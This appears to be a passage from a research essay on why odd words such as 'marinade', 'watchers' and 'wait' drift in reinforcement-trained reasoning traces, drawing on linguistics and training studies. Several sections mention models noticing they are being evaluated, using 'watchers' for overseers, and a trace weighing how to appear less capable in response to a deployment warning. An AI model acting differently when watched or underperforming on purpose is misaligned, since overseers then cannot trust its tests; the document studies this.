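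Reinforcement learning might easily repurpose one of these tokens, since the base model has learned so little about how to use them, but "marinade" seems unlikely to be one. A word that occurred once in every ten million tokens would still occur 100,000 times in a trillion, and OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens. The confirmed cases are mostly usernames, fragments of code, pieces of longer tokens and, in GPT-4o's tokenizer, Chinese advertising phrases.

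*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* found about 936 tokens in gpt-oss whose embeddings suggested that they had never occurred in training. They were all reserved control tokens and stray bytes, not English words. The finding may not hold for o3, which may have trained on different text, and one commenter on the post warned that many factors affect the size of an embedding. The simplest check for o3 is to ask it to repeat the word exactly, as Land and Bartolo did with closed models.

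A weaker version of the idea could still hold. Moderately rare words might have less firmly fixed embeddings than common ones, and so change more easily. That would be hard to distinguish from an effect of word frequency.

### An experiment to settle it

The most direct test compares pairs of words that differ in token count but have the same part of speech, similar meanings and nearly equal base probabilities at the positions where they are most likely. The researcher trains an open model with RLVR and records which word in each pair gains more in log-odds. If tokenization had no effect, the probability that the one-token word would gain more in at least 60 of 100 pairs would be about 0.03. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the same words gain more each time.

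It is hard to find pairs of equally common words where only one has its own token, because common words nearly always have their own tokens. The best place to look is around the point where the tokenizer stopped merging. Words just above and just below that cutoff should be about equally common, so frequency would be unlikely to explain a difference in drift between the two groups.

A researcher could also keep the word and change how the tokenizer splits it. For example, deleting the last merge that builds "overshadow" leaves it in pieces. The researcher would then train the model further on ordinary text, so that it gets used to the new split, and run the same reinforcement learning on the edited and unedited versions. If a word that drifts in one version drifts just as far in the other, its token count doesn't matter. *GlitchPatch* (2026) already retokenizes words in an existing model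 to repair glitch tokens without changing the model's weights.

### Does an odd word replace a close neighbour?

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a forum post, proposes that a strange word, or its first token, has an embedding very close to that of the word the model would otherwise have chosen. The author calls the idea "very speculative" and asks readers to find its flaws.

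The idea that drift replaces words with others that have similar embeddings is somewhat plausible, because tokens with similar embeddings tend to have similar meanings. It would fit the use of "watchers" in place of "observers". It doesn't help with "marinade", because no reader has identified a word it might have replaced. It also can't explain why "watchers" replaced "observers" rather than the reverse, because the distance between their embeddings is the same in both directions.

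A more serious problem comes from how the model turns embeddings into probabilities. Write h for the model's internal state and e for a token's output embedding. The logit is the product h · e, so for any two tokens

log(probability of "watchers" / probability of "observers") = h · (e_watchers − e_observers)

The closer the two embeddings are, the less this ratio can change from one context to another. Training that raises "observers" will therefore tend to raise a close neighbour too. This could explain how a useless word gains some probability, but it makes it harder to explain how one neighbour could displace the other, unless training moves their embeddings apart.

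The post also argues that strange words receive stronger rewards as training goes on, because the average reward rises. But if the advantage is measured against the average, a success's advantage shrinks as the average rises, from +0.75 when a quarter of attempts succeed to +0.1 when 90% do.

Researchers could test the rest of the conjecture on an open model. At each position where an odd word has become the trained model's first choice, they would measure how close that word's embedding is to the embedding of the base model's first choice. They should compare this distance with the distances from the base model's first choice to its other leading candidates, because words that fit the same slot in a sentence tend to have similar embeddings.

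### Are the traces being compressed?

The last conjecture is that odd language is efficient. If the developer penalizes long traces, training rewards the model for putting more information into each token. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used such a penalty for o3.

A forum user tested one consequence of this idea on Qwen3 models, using the entropy of their token frequencies. If f is the share of all tokens that a particular token makes up, the entropy in bits is

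H = −Σ f × log₂ f

Four tokens used equally often give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. A model that conveys more information per token should use its vocabulary more evenly, which would raise the entropy.

The experiment found the reverse. On the same prompts, traces from the reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3-4B had about 0.7 bits less entropy than reasoning from a version tuned only to follow instructions, which is equivalent to a vocabulary about 40% smaller. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B also had lower entropy than both its ordinary answers and text from its base model.

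The author doesn't consider this strong evidence. Text written for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration that raise the entropy without adding much information. Training might remove these first and compress the reasoning later, so entropy would fall and then rise. The author found no public training run with enough checkpoints to check this. The measure also gives only an upper limit on the information in a text, because it ignores word order. A model could recite the Bible from memory and produce text with high measured entropy, even though each word would be almost certain given the words before it.

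The choice of models is another limitation. One participant in the o3 discussion had read traces from Qwen and DeepSeek models and found none of o3's strange vocabulary in them, so the test may reveal little about those words. A more informative test would compare checkpoints of one model on problems they all solve, to see whether later checkpoints need fewer tokens.

Compression would explain o3's grammar better than its vocabulary. "They can inspect vantage of conversation" leaves out "the" twice, which saves two tokens. But writing "vantage" instead of "view" presumably saves nothing, and each repetition of "they parted disclaim marinade" adds at least four tokens.

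## Do words with loose or many meanings drift more? Evidence from human language

Base probability and tokenization both concern how easily a model can produce a word, but the word's meaning might matter too. "Vantage" can suggest a place, an advantage or a point of view, so it might take on a new use more easily than "thermometer". Nobody seems to have tested this on reasoning traces, but linguists have asked the same question about human languages for more than a century, and some have made predictions.

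### How "very" lost its meaning

Semantic bleaching is the loss of a word's specific meaning as its use widens. It often accompanies grammaticalization, in which an ordinary word or phrase takes on a grammatical function, as "going to" did when it came to mark the future.

"Very" once meant "true". Breban and Davidse (2016), in *The history of very*, traced its uses through historical texts and dictionary citations. English borrowed the word around 1250 in set phrases for "the true Jesus" and "the true cross", and it then became an ordinary adjective. Next it began to strengthen nouns, as in "the very beginning", and then to mean something like "even", as in a threat to "the very existence" of a people. It began to strengthen adjectives, as in "a very old man", only after that. "The very same day" and "very many things" came later still. The old meaning survives only in archaic phrases such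 as "very God from very God".

Each step in this history is small. A man who is truly old is presumably old to a high degree, so a listener could take "very old" in either sense. Breban and Davidse attribute the change partly to inferences like this, and also to analogy and to the use of "very" next to new words. The earliest steps are the least certain, because their main corpus has only one use of "very" from before 1350.

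Hopper and Traugott (2003), in *The hypothesis of unidirectionality*, argue that bleaching is balanced in early grammaticalization, because a word gains newer, more abstract meanings as it loses older, more concrete ones. For example, "very" lost the meaning "true" but came to mark the degree of adjectives. Nobody has found a new function that "marinade" gained in o3's traces.

Bybee (2011), in *Usage-Based Theory and Grammaticalization*, uses "in spite of" to show how repetition contributes to changes in meaning. "Spite" meant defiance or contempt, and the phrase originally applied to a person, such as an enemy. Speakers extended it to laws, customs and physical obstacles. Since an obstacle makes success surprising, listeners often inferred surprise, and the inference became part of the meaning. People now use the phrase even when there is no obstacle, as in "in spite of what you hear".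 Bybee argues that repetition doesn't cause such a change but is necessary for it to take hold. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a new use can spread only if the model keeps writing it.

Repetition also turns phrases into units. People store and produce "in spite of" as a whole, and the "spite" in it now has little connection with "spite" elsewhere. o3's stock phrase "they parted disclaim marinade" could be an extreme case. If so, we would need to explain the phrase as a whole, and the dictionary meaning of "marinade" may be irrelevant to it.

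### Predicting which adverbs bleach

The closest precedent for forecasting drift is a study of adverbs like "terribly" and "insanely". These adverbs first described manner ("singing terribly") and later became intensifiers, words that mean roughly "very" ("terribly sorry"). *From insanely jealous to insanely delicious* (Luo, Jurafsky and Levin, 2019) followed 250 of them through English fiction from 1850 to 1999 and compared them with 178 adverbs of similar frequency that had not become intensifiers, such as "quietly" and "newly".

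They measured bleaching with word embeddings trained separately on each decade's books. Words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. As an adverb bleaches, its embedding should move towards that of "very" and away from those of words related to its root, such as "savage" and "fierce" for "wildly". The adverb should also modify a wider range of adjectives. In 1850 "terribly" appeared with "deformed", "diseased" and "fatal", and in 1990 with "important", "generous" and "pregnant".

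The intensifiers showed all three trends, though the movement away from their roots was statistically significant with only one of two kinds of embedding. The comparison adverbs also came to modify a wider range of adjectives, probably because the later decades contain more text. Without the comparison group, Luo and colleagues could easily have mistaken this effect of corpus growth for bleaching.

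In their second study, they asked which adverbs would bleach next. They suspected that the change starts where an adverb modifies an adjective close to its own meaning. In "awfully dirty", a reader can take "awfully" to mean "in an awful way" or just "very", and the phrase means much the same either way. In "awfully behaved", it can only mean "in an awful way". After enough ambiguous uses, people can settle on "very" and begin to say "awfully nice". As they expected, adverbs that modified adjectives close to their own meaning at the start of a decade bleached faster over the next ten years, on all three measures.

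This result is encouraging for forecasting, but it was not a blind forecast. Luo and colleagues already knew which adverbs had become intensifiers, and they chose a comparison group without the kinds of meaning that tend to produce intensifiers, although "bitterly" is on both lists. Measurement error could also create some of the decade-by-decade result. If the vector for "wildly" is by chance too close to the one for "fierce" in one decade, "wildly" will seem unusually close both to its root and to the adjectives it modifies. When the error disappears in the next decade, "wildly" will seem to have bleached.

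Reasoning traces may contain ambiguous contexts of the same kind. Suppose a model playing a repeated game writes that it should "maximize the scoreboard". This could mean the game's score or the model's own, and both readings lead to the same move. If training reinforces many such sentences, the model might start using "scoreboard" in the second sense in tasks that contain no game. This is a conjecture, but it suggests counting, before training, how many of a word's uses in the base model's traces would make sense under both the old meaning and the suspected new one. A researcher would have to guess the new meaning in advance, which seems feasible for words about scoring and oversight but not for words like "marinade".

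### Two proposed laws

Luo and colleagues looked at the words that appear near a given word. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, tested the effect of the number of meanings more directly, using six collections of historical text in English, French, German and Chinese. They proposed two laws. The law of conformity holds that frequent words change meaning more slowly. The law of innovation holds that, among equally frequent words, those with more meanings change faster.

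They too trained embeddings for each decade. Every training run gives the vectors an arbitrary orientation, so they rotated each decade's set to fit the next one as closely as possible. A word's rate of change was then the cosine distance between its vectors v₁ and v₂ from consecutive decades:

Δ(w) = 1 − (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

This measure is zero if the two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. The vector for "broadcast", for example, moved from near "seed" and "scatter" to near "radio" and "transmit".

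Dictionaries differ in how many senses they list for a word, so Hamilton and colleagues measured the variety of its contexts instead. They linked words that occur together more often than expected by chance, then checked how many pairs of a word's neighbours (the words linked to it) were also linked to each other. Suppose "postage" has four neighbours, including "mail" and "letter", which form six pairs. These neighbours tend to occur together, so perhaps five of the pairs would be linked, and "postage" would get a low score for variety. A word with unrelated senses would score high because its neighbours would rarely be linked to each other.

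The results fitted the formula

Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^a × d(w)^b

where f is the word's frequency and d its diversity score. Depending on the collection, a was between −1.24 and −0.30, and b between 0.08 and 0.53. At face value, an exponent of −0.5 for frequency means that a word 100 times as common changes a tenth as fast. But Hamilton and colleagues standardized the change scores before fitting the formula, so the exponents are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

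Frequency and number of meanings are hard to separate. The linguist George Zipf reported in 1945 that common words have more senses, and in these collections the correlation between frequency and diversity ranged from 0.45 to 0.8. Take exponents of −0.5 and 0.3, and compare two words, one of which is 100 times as common as the other and has four times its diversity score. The commoner word would change at

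100^(−0.5) × 4^0.3 ≈ 0.15

times the rate of the other. Anyone who looked only at the diversity scores would conclude that more meanings slow a word down. The same mistake is possible with traces, because a word that fits many contexts will tend to be common in the base model's output. A test of flexibility has to compare words of equal frequency.

In reasoning traces, the diversity score would also mix up a word's semantic flexibility with its role as a discourse marker, which is supposed to be a separate predictor. The score's top ten words in English fiction included "yet", "also", "still" and "quite", and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias towards discourse words like "also".

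Even if the law of conformity is right, common words can still undergo some kinds of change. Bybee argues in *From Usage to Grammar* that grammaticalization affects the high-frequency instances of a construction. The abstract of her talk *Mechanisms of change and frequency effects across levels* adds that some mechanisms of change affect frequent units first, while others affect rare units first.

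### The same laws in shuffled books

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) raise a serious objection to both laws in *Outta Control*. They repeated the analysis on English fiction from 1900 to 1999, and then again after shuffling the text among the decades. The laws still appeared in the shuffled text, even though each "decade" contained material from the whole century and no word could really change meaning from one to the next.

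| | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variation in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variation explained by frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
| Effect of number of meanings (standardized) | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The main cause is sampling noise. Suppose that in every decade "crane" is equally likely to occur near "bird" or near "steel". If it occurs ten times per decade, the split might be 7 to 3 in one decade and 4 to 6 in the next, which gives a cosine distance of 0.16. If it occurs a thousand times, the splits might be 520 to 480 and 490 to 510, which gives a distance of 0.002. The rare word seems to have changed at least eighty times as much, though neither has changed. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that for vectors of simple counts, the expected distance falls as frequency rises. Under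 certain conditions it also grows with the number of meanings, because samples can differ more when a word's contexts are varied.

Both laws may still be partly true. The real decades still had an advantage of 8 percentage points in the third row of the table. Dubossarsky and colleagues also tried simpler vectors, without the compression step that reintroduced most of the noise. With these vectors, the effect of number of meanings was 0.49 in the real decades and −0.52 in the shuffled ones, so the shuffled text did not reproduce it. But frequency and number of meanings together explained only 9% of the variation.

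The two groups also used different embeddings. Hamilton and colleagues chose theirs partly because they expected word frequency to distort the kind used for the table. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results with Hamilton's kind in one of their control tests, which weakens the argument that Hamilton's choice avoided the distortion but doesn't rule it out.

The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes the debate as open. It also reports that at least the law of conformity holds between texts from different genres or political groups. This could matter for traces, because the outputs of a base model and its trained version are more like texts from two genres than texts from two centuries. However, sampling noise would produce the same pattern. On this evidence, having many meanings probably makes a word slightly more likely to change in human language,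 but that is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Measuring flexibility in a model

The quickest way to measure how many meanings a word has is to count the senses listed in a dictionary. However, a dictionary describes English as lexicographers see it, which may differ from what the base model learned, and it omits most names and abbreviations.

A researcher could instead use the base model's own vectors to measure how varied a word's uses are. The model's internal state at a word depends on the text before it, so each use of the word has a different vector. The researcher could collect 200 uses of each word from the base model's traces and average the cosine distance between all pairs of vectors for that word. Words with more varied uses will have a higher average distance.

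This can mislead a researcher who measures drift in the same way. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that the expected cosine distance between two random uses of an unchanged word equals the variance of its vectors. If drift means the average distance between a use from the base model and a use from the trained model, every word with widely spread vectors will seem to have drifted, and flexibility will seem to predict drift even if no word has changed. To avoid this, the researcher can pool the uses from both models, split them at random into two groups, and measure the average distance between uses in different groups. Only the amount by which the original distance exceeds this one counts as drift. The base model should compute the vectors for both sets of text, because training also changes the model's internal states.

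A third measure is the number of places where the word is plausible. Let p be the word's base probability at each position in a large sample of traces. The effective number of positions is then

N = (Σ p)² / Σ p²

Two words can each have an expected two uses per million tokens but different values of N. If one has a probability of 0.2 at ten positions and almost zero elsewhere, N = 4 / 0.4 = 10. If the other has a probability of 0.002 at 1,000 positions, N = 4 / 0.004 = 1,000. Doubling every probability would leave N the same, so N doesn't automatically rise with frequency. The 1,000 positions might all be in repeats of the same stock phrase, but grouping similar contexts before counting would correct for that.

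The example also shows that flexibility could slow drift. The basic training step moves a word faster at positions where the word is already likely, so at equal advantage the word with ten likely positions moves 100 times faster at each of them than the flexible word does at any of its 1,000. This is the opposite of the law of innovation. The flexible word could catch up if the small updates at its many positions reinforce one another through the model's shared parameters, but nobody has measured whether they do.

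### What happened to "Redwood", "autop" and "watchers"

OpenAI found that the broad meaning "Redwood" took on in o3's traces varied between test scenarios but usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment. A few stranger uses, such as references to mine safety, mostly occurred when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research. METR described the attribution as incorrect, but OpenAI's researchers leave open whether it was a mistake, since the model may have been using the name for evaluators in general. People use "Kleenex" in a similar way for tissues of any brand. Labellers could distinguish a mistake from general use by checking whether the traces also mention facts about the real organisation, such as its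 staff or papers, or use the name where only a general word would fit.

The meaning of "autop" is less clear. o3's traces refer to an "OpenAI autop grader", and one reader assumed "autop" was the name of a particular piece of software. A researcher who had studied the traces thought it was more likely shorthand for many things connected with a test harness, the software that runs and scores a test. In one trace, for example, "autop-run" seems to mean the harness itself. He guessed that the word comes from AutoPrompt, a method for automatically generating prompts. He also reran a word count on the checkpoints and found that "autop" started near zero and rose significantly during training, as o3's other unusual terms did.

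The meaning of "watchers" changed only slightly, and arguably in the opposite direction from bleaching. In ordinary English the word covers anyone who watches anything, but in late traces it has narrowed, increasingly meaning overseers outside the test.

None of these words seems to have had an unusual number of meanings beforehand. "Redwood" was a tree and a few proper names, "watchers" had a plain meaning, and "autop" isn't in ordinary dictionaries. The three words don't support the law of innovation, but they can't refute it either, since people noticed them because they had changed. All three relate to tests and the people or programs that run them, a subject the model had reason to write about more and more. Frequent use in ambiguous sentences, as in Luo and colleagues' account, seems to explain the drift better than a large number of senses does.

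### Are "disclaim" and "marinade" just filler?

Some readers of o3's traces think its oddest words have no meaning to predict. One commenter compared them to padding and thought they might shift the model's internal state in some simple direction.

The commenter asked o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle and scattered words like "marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow" through the request. o3 did the task without remarking on them. When the commenter used "glitch", "quantum", "neural" and "buffer" instead, o3 described them in its reasoning as a stylistic choice. The commenter took this to suggest that o3 treats its own odd vocabulary as something to skip over.

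Another commenter tried to repeat this and wasn't convinced. With the identical prompt containing "glitch" and "quantum", o3's output mentioned the words only in passing, in a remark about using few starting digits "for a more glitchy feel". The commenter then replaced o3's odd words with rough synonyms, such as "renounce", "sauce" and "vista". The output barely mentioned these either, apart from a claim that the user wanted to renounce "references", which was not in the prompt.

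The original experiment has other weaknesses. A sudoku with a glitch theme is easier to imagine than one with a "disclaim" theme, so o3 had more reason to comment on the comparison words. Training data also contains a lot of stray text, which models learn to ignore. Users can read only a summary of o3's reasoning, and the summary could have omitted a remark. One of the three uses of "disclaim" in the prompt was misspelled.

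A proper version would use many prompts, and comparison words with similar frequency and no obvious theme. If o3 remarked on ordinary words in half of its answers and on its own odd words in a fifth, about 36 answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear result would show only how o3 responds to these words in a user's message. To learn how they affect a trace, someone would have to delete or replace them there and let the model continue, and only OpenAI can do that with o3.

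The traces also provide grammatical evidence, which differs from word to word. "Disclaim" often behaves like a verb. In one trace, "They disclaim" introduces the developer's warning that a model that does well at physics won't be deployed, so the word seems to mean "state". The researcher who had studied the traces said that readers can often roughly understand phrases like "disclaim illusions of" something. "Overshadow" is sometimes used as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow". In "we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent", one commenter read it as a noun, but the commenter who proposed the padding idea thought the sentence read better without it.

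"Illusions" and "marinade" are the best candidates for filler, because the second commenter found no case where o3 had changed their form to fit a sentence. But the words around "marinade" are far too regular for random padding. The person who proposed the padding idea acknowledged that a hundred repeats of the same four-word phrase didn't look like pure padding. A fixed phrase could still be filler as a whole, just as people say "you know what I mean" without wanting an answer.

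Bleached words and filler should leave different patterns in the text. "Very" has lost most of its meaning but still comes before adjectives, adverbs and a few other kinds of word, whereas filler could occur anywhere. A researcher could tag the parts of speech of the words on either side of each odd word, leaving out stock phrases, and check whether they vary more than they do around ordinary words of the same frequency. Judging from the published fragments, "disclaim" would probably look like a word with a loose new meaning and "marinade" like filler. The two kinds of word would then need separate forecasts, and semantic flexibility could help only with forecasting words that take on loose new meanings.

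### Who has to understand the word?

Words in human language change among people who need to understand one another. If one person starts using "vantage" to mean "record", others will be confused and may object, and the new use will disappear unless enough of them adopt it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that common words may be stable because people are less willing to accept a new use of a word they hear every day. They also suggest that people may simply make more mistakes with rare words.

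A reasoning trace has no such audience. In the simplest RLVR, it only has to lead the model that wrote it to a rewarded answer. Each training step changes that model as both writer and reader, so no older speakers have to accept a new use of a word. This removes one of the two proposed reasons for the law of conformity, that speakers object to new uses of common words. The other reason, mistakes with rare words, might carry over, since a base model has seen fewer examples of those words.

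The model still has to interpret its own earlier words correctly. If it writes "vantage" for "record" early in a trace and interprets the word differently 2,000 tokens later, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and training will discourage the confusion. But this pressure applies only within a single trace, and only when the word affects the answer. The model could use "vantage" in one sense for programming and another for survey questions without losing reward, whereas two people who did this would soon misunderstand each other. The researcher in the forum discussion guessed that o3's odd words had ended up roughly like this, with meanings that vary by context and are close to standard English but don't match it.

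Reinforcement learning also lacks some human causes of bleaching. Luo and colleagues quote the linguist Dwight Bolinger's observation that emphatic words go stale and speakers replace them, which helps explain why English keeps producing new intensifiers. A reward for correct answers does not favour replacing overused words, so the words a model uses often should accumulate over training rather than give way to new ones.

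Researchers could test how much the lack of an outside reader matters by training two copies of an open model on the same problems. The first would write both the trace and the answer, as usual. The second would write only the trace, and a frozen copy of the base model would read it and give the answer. The frozen copy can't learn new meanings, so the second model would get less reward when its wording led to wrong answers. If new meanings appeared only in the first model, the lack of an outside reader would be the likely reason. Filler might survive in both, as long as it didn't change the frozen copy's answers.

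## Are discourse markers such as "wait" and "so" most at risk?

A word's role in a trace may matter more than its range of meanings. Discourse markers connect stretches of text or signal a move from one to the next. In a reasoning trace, "but" and "however" mark a contrast, "so" and "therefore" a consequence, "wait" and "actually" a correction, and "first" and "now" the next step of a plan.

Discourse markers add little factual content. "So x must be even" and "x must be even" make the same claim about x. But a marker can determine what the model writes next. If a trace has reached "The answer is 12", the model will probably check the calculation after writing "Wait" and finish after writing "So". When 12 is wrong, only the trace with "Wait" has much chance of a reward.

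Training should therefore act strongly on discourse markers if the base model is unsure which one to write and the choice affects the result.

### Measuring the uncertainty

Token entropy measures how unsure a model is about its next token. The formula is the one used earlier for the frequencies of tokens in a whole text, but here it applies to the model's probabilities at a single position, with natural logarithms:

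H = −Σ p × log p

After a finished step: "so" 0.4, "but" 0.3, "wait" 0.3, so H = 1.09

In the middle of a formula: "x" 0.99, "y" 0.01, so H = 0.06

(The probabilities are invented.) Uncertainty matters because training moves an undecided choice faster. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, and attempts with the first token have an average advantage that is higher by d. The earlier rule for logits then gives

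average change in log-odds ∝ 2 × p × (1 − p) × d

The average change is 0.5 × d when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 × d, or 25 times smaller, when p is 0.99. If d is zero, the choice doesn't matter and the average change is zero whatever the value of p.

### Which words sit at the forks

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the next-token entropy at more than a million positions in traces by Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. At just over half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, slightly less than the 0.693 of an even choice between two words.

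Wang, Yu and colleagues then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "also", "since" and "because", and words that set up a problem, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch at them.

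To check this, they changed the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random when it is high and more predictable when it is low. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense.

This list is close to a list of discourse markers, but a forecaster shouldn't simply copy it. Qwen3-8B had already learned to write long reasoning traces, so its forking words may differ from a base model's. Entropy is also measured at each position, so the same word can appear where entropy is high or low. "Wait" might be one of several options after a finished step but almost certain after "Hold on,".

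Not all forks are discourse markers, either. In the earlier example, where the base model gave "observers" a probability of 0.6, "monitors" 0.3 and "watchers" 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, well inside the top fifth. A choice between near-synonyms can be as uncertain as a choice between "so" and "but". If uncertainty exposes a word to drift, ordinary nouns are exposed too.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

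Wang, Yu and colleagues also tested how much of the learning happens at the forks. They trained three base models with standard DAPO, and separately with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |
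| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |

Training only on the forks, a fifth of the tokens, did not hurt the smallest model and helped the larger ones. Training only on the other 80% gave much worse results. The models trained on forks also wrote longer traces than those trained on all tokens (about 12,200 tokens instead of 9,600 for the largest model on AIME 2024), which may account for some of their advantage. The effect went in the same direction for a Llama model, but its scores were so low that Wang, Yu and colleagues find the result less convincing.

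These results measure accuracy, not vocabulary. Counting words in the traces from both kinds of run would show whether the updates at forks also cause the drift. If a word became just as frequent when training used only the most uncertain 20% of tokens, its rise would have to come from updates at those positions.

The forks are fairly easy to find in advance. After 1,360 steps of training on the 14-billion-parameter model, 86.7% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance. Both models' entropy was measured on traces the trained model wrote, so the figure doesn't show that the base model's own traces would contain the same kinds of fork.

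But the words can change even when the pattern of entropy is stable. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.95 and "but" 0.05, and training swaps the two probabilities. The entropy is 0.20 before and after, yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.49, far above the threshold for a high-divergence position.

*Sparse but Critical* also found changes at positions where the base model was confident, and these were more common under DAPO than under SimpleRL, and more common with the looser clip limit. Some positions where the base model was unsure hardly changed. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to where cautious training will change the model's predictions, but a weaker one for DAPO. It also doesn't show which words at a fork will become more likely.

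### "But" and "So" in one model, "Wait" in another

Huan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation and drew word clouds of the tokens that changed rank on mathematics problems. "But" and "So" stood out for the model trained with reinforcement learning, while the cloud for the model trained by imitation mixed such words with many unrelated to the task.

Both models were also asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. In the reinforcement-learned model's answer, only 14 tokens had a different rank in the base model, including the brackets, "formally" and "but". The imitating model's answer had 158, including six uses of "Wait" as well as "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Writing a resignation email seldom requires much reconsideration, so the model had probably learned to use these words from the solutions it imitated.

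In this experiment, reinforcement learning promoted "but" and "so", and imitation promoted "wait". This is some evidence that discourse markers are more likely to drift, but word clouds favour common words such as "so". A fairer test would compare the share of discourse markers' uses that changed rank with the share for equally common words of other kinds, such as "value" or "number".

How far discourse markers drift also depends on whether drift is measured as a ratio or as an absolute increase. In the invented figures used earlier, a common word that doubles in frequency gains 5,000 uses per million tokens, while "watchers" rises 200-fold but gains only 398. Discourse markers could therefore account for most of the extra words in a trace and still be missing from a list of the largest ratios.

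### What happens when a model can't write "wait"?

If "wait" spreads because it helps, preventing a trained model from writing it should lower accuracy. Three studies from June 2025 tested roughly this, with conflicting results.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected words that often opened a new paragraph in traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "maybe" and "check". They blocked every token containing a listed word, except false matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

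With the ban, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 66.7% to 68.0%, and its traces became 31% shorter. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 62.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and fell from 66.7% to 64.4% for Qwen3-32B. With five runs of each of the test's 30 problems, QwQ-32B's gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 150. These results show no clear effect of the ban on accuracy in the three models.

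Smaller Qwen3 models lost far more, over 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. They were trained to imitate a larger model, and Wang, Feng and colleagues argue that such models depend on the copied structure of the traces. But the size of these models could also be the reason, since they had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the Qwen3 model that lost less had 32 billion.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) complicates the argument about imitation. It tested an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which had been trained on R1's traces. Making "wait", "hmm", "however", "but" and similar words less likely reduced the model's accuracy only slightly and shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens each. This study penalized the words instead of banning them completely, and it used different problems, so the two results may be compatible.

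Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. At each step of a trace, they estimated how much the model's internal state revealed about the correct answer. The estimate rose sharply at no more than about 5% of steps. When they converted the internal states at those steps into words, they often got "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Blocking these words lowered accuracy on mathematics considerably, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

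Random tokens are a weak comparison unless they are about as common as the blocked words. Most tokens in a vocabulary seldom occur in mathematics problems, so a model loses little when it can't write them. Blocking "the" or "is" would probably lower accuracy too, but that wouldn't show that these words have a special role in reasoning.

The disagreement may come partly from which words each study blocked. Qian and colleagues blocked "So", but Wang, Feng and colleagues did not. Perhaps a model can do without most of its self-correction words but needs the words it uses to draw conclusions. Blocking each group of words separately in the same model would test this.

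These experiments also can't fully separate a word from its function. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times when it could write "wait". With the word banned, it still checked its solution, but it started the check another way and skipped most of the useless repeats. As with removing "watchers" from a finished model, a ban doesn't show whether the word helped when it first spread.

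### Does "wait" still signal a change of mind?

Five derivations of the same algebra suggest that "wait" sometimes introduces no real reconsideration. If that became more common over training, it would resemble bleaching, because "wait" would still appear but would no longer mean "I may have made a mistake".

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for real changes of course in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. GPT-4o then judged whether a trace had dropped one strategy for another. Its judgements on mathematics agreed well with those of human labellers (kappa 0.79).

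Only 6.31% of traces contained such a shift, and the share did not grow with training. For the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

Separated by task, accuracy in mathematics was 14.4% with a shift in reasoning and 32.7% without. In crosswords, it was 20.1% with a shift and 9.6% without, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the difficulty of each clue. Adjusting for problem difficulty also reduced the gap in mathematics from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts reduce accuracy, since they may be more likely in traces that have already gone wrong.

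These findings make it doubtful that "wait" usually signals insight, but they don't show that its meaning has drifted. The detector relied on explicit cues such as "wait" and "actually", so it would have missed any change of strategy without one. More importantly, the study measured how many traces contain a real shift, but showing bleaching would require measuring what share of the uses of "wait" lead to a shift, and how that share changes between checkpoints. If most uses already led to no shift in the base model, training hasn't changed the word's meaning.

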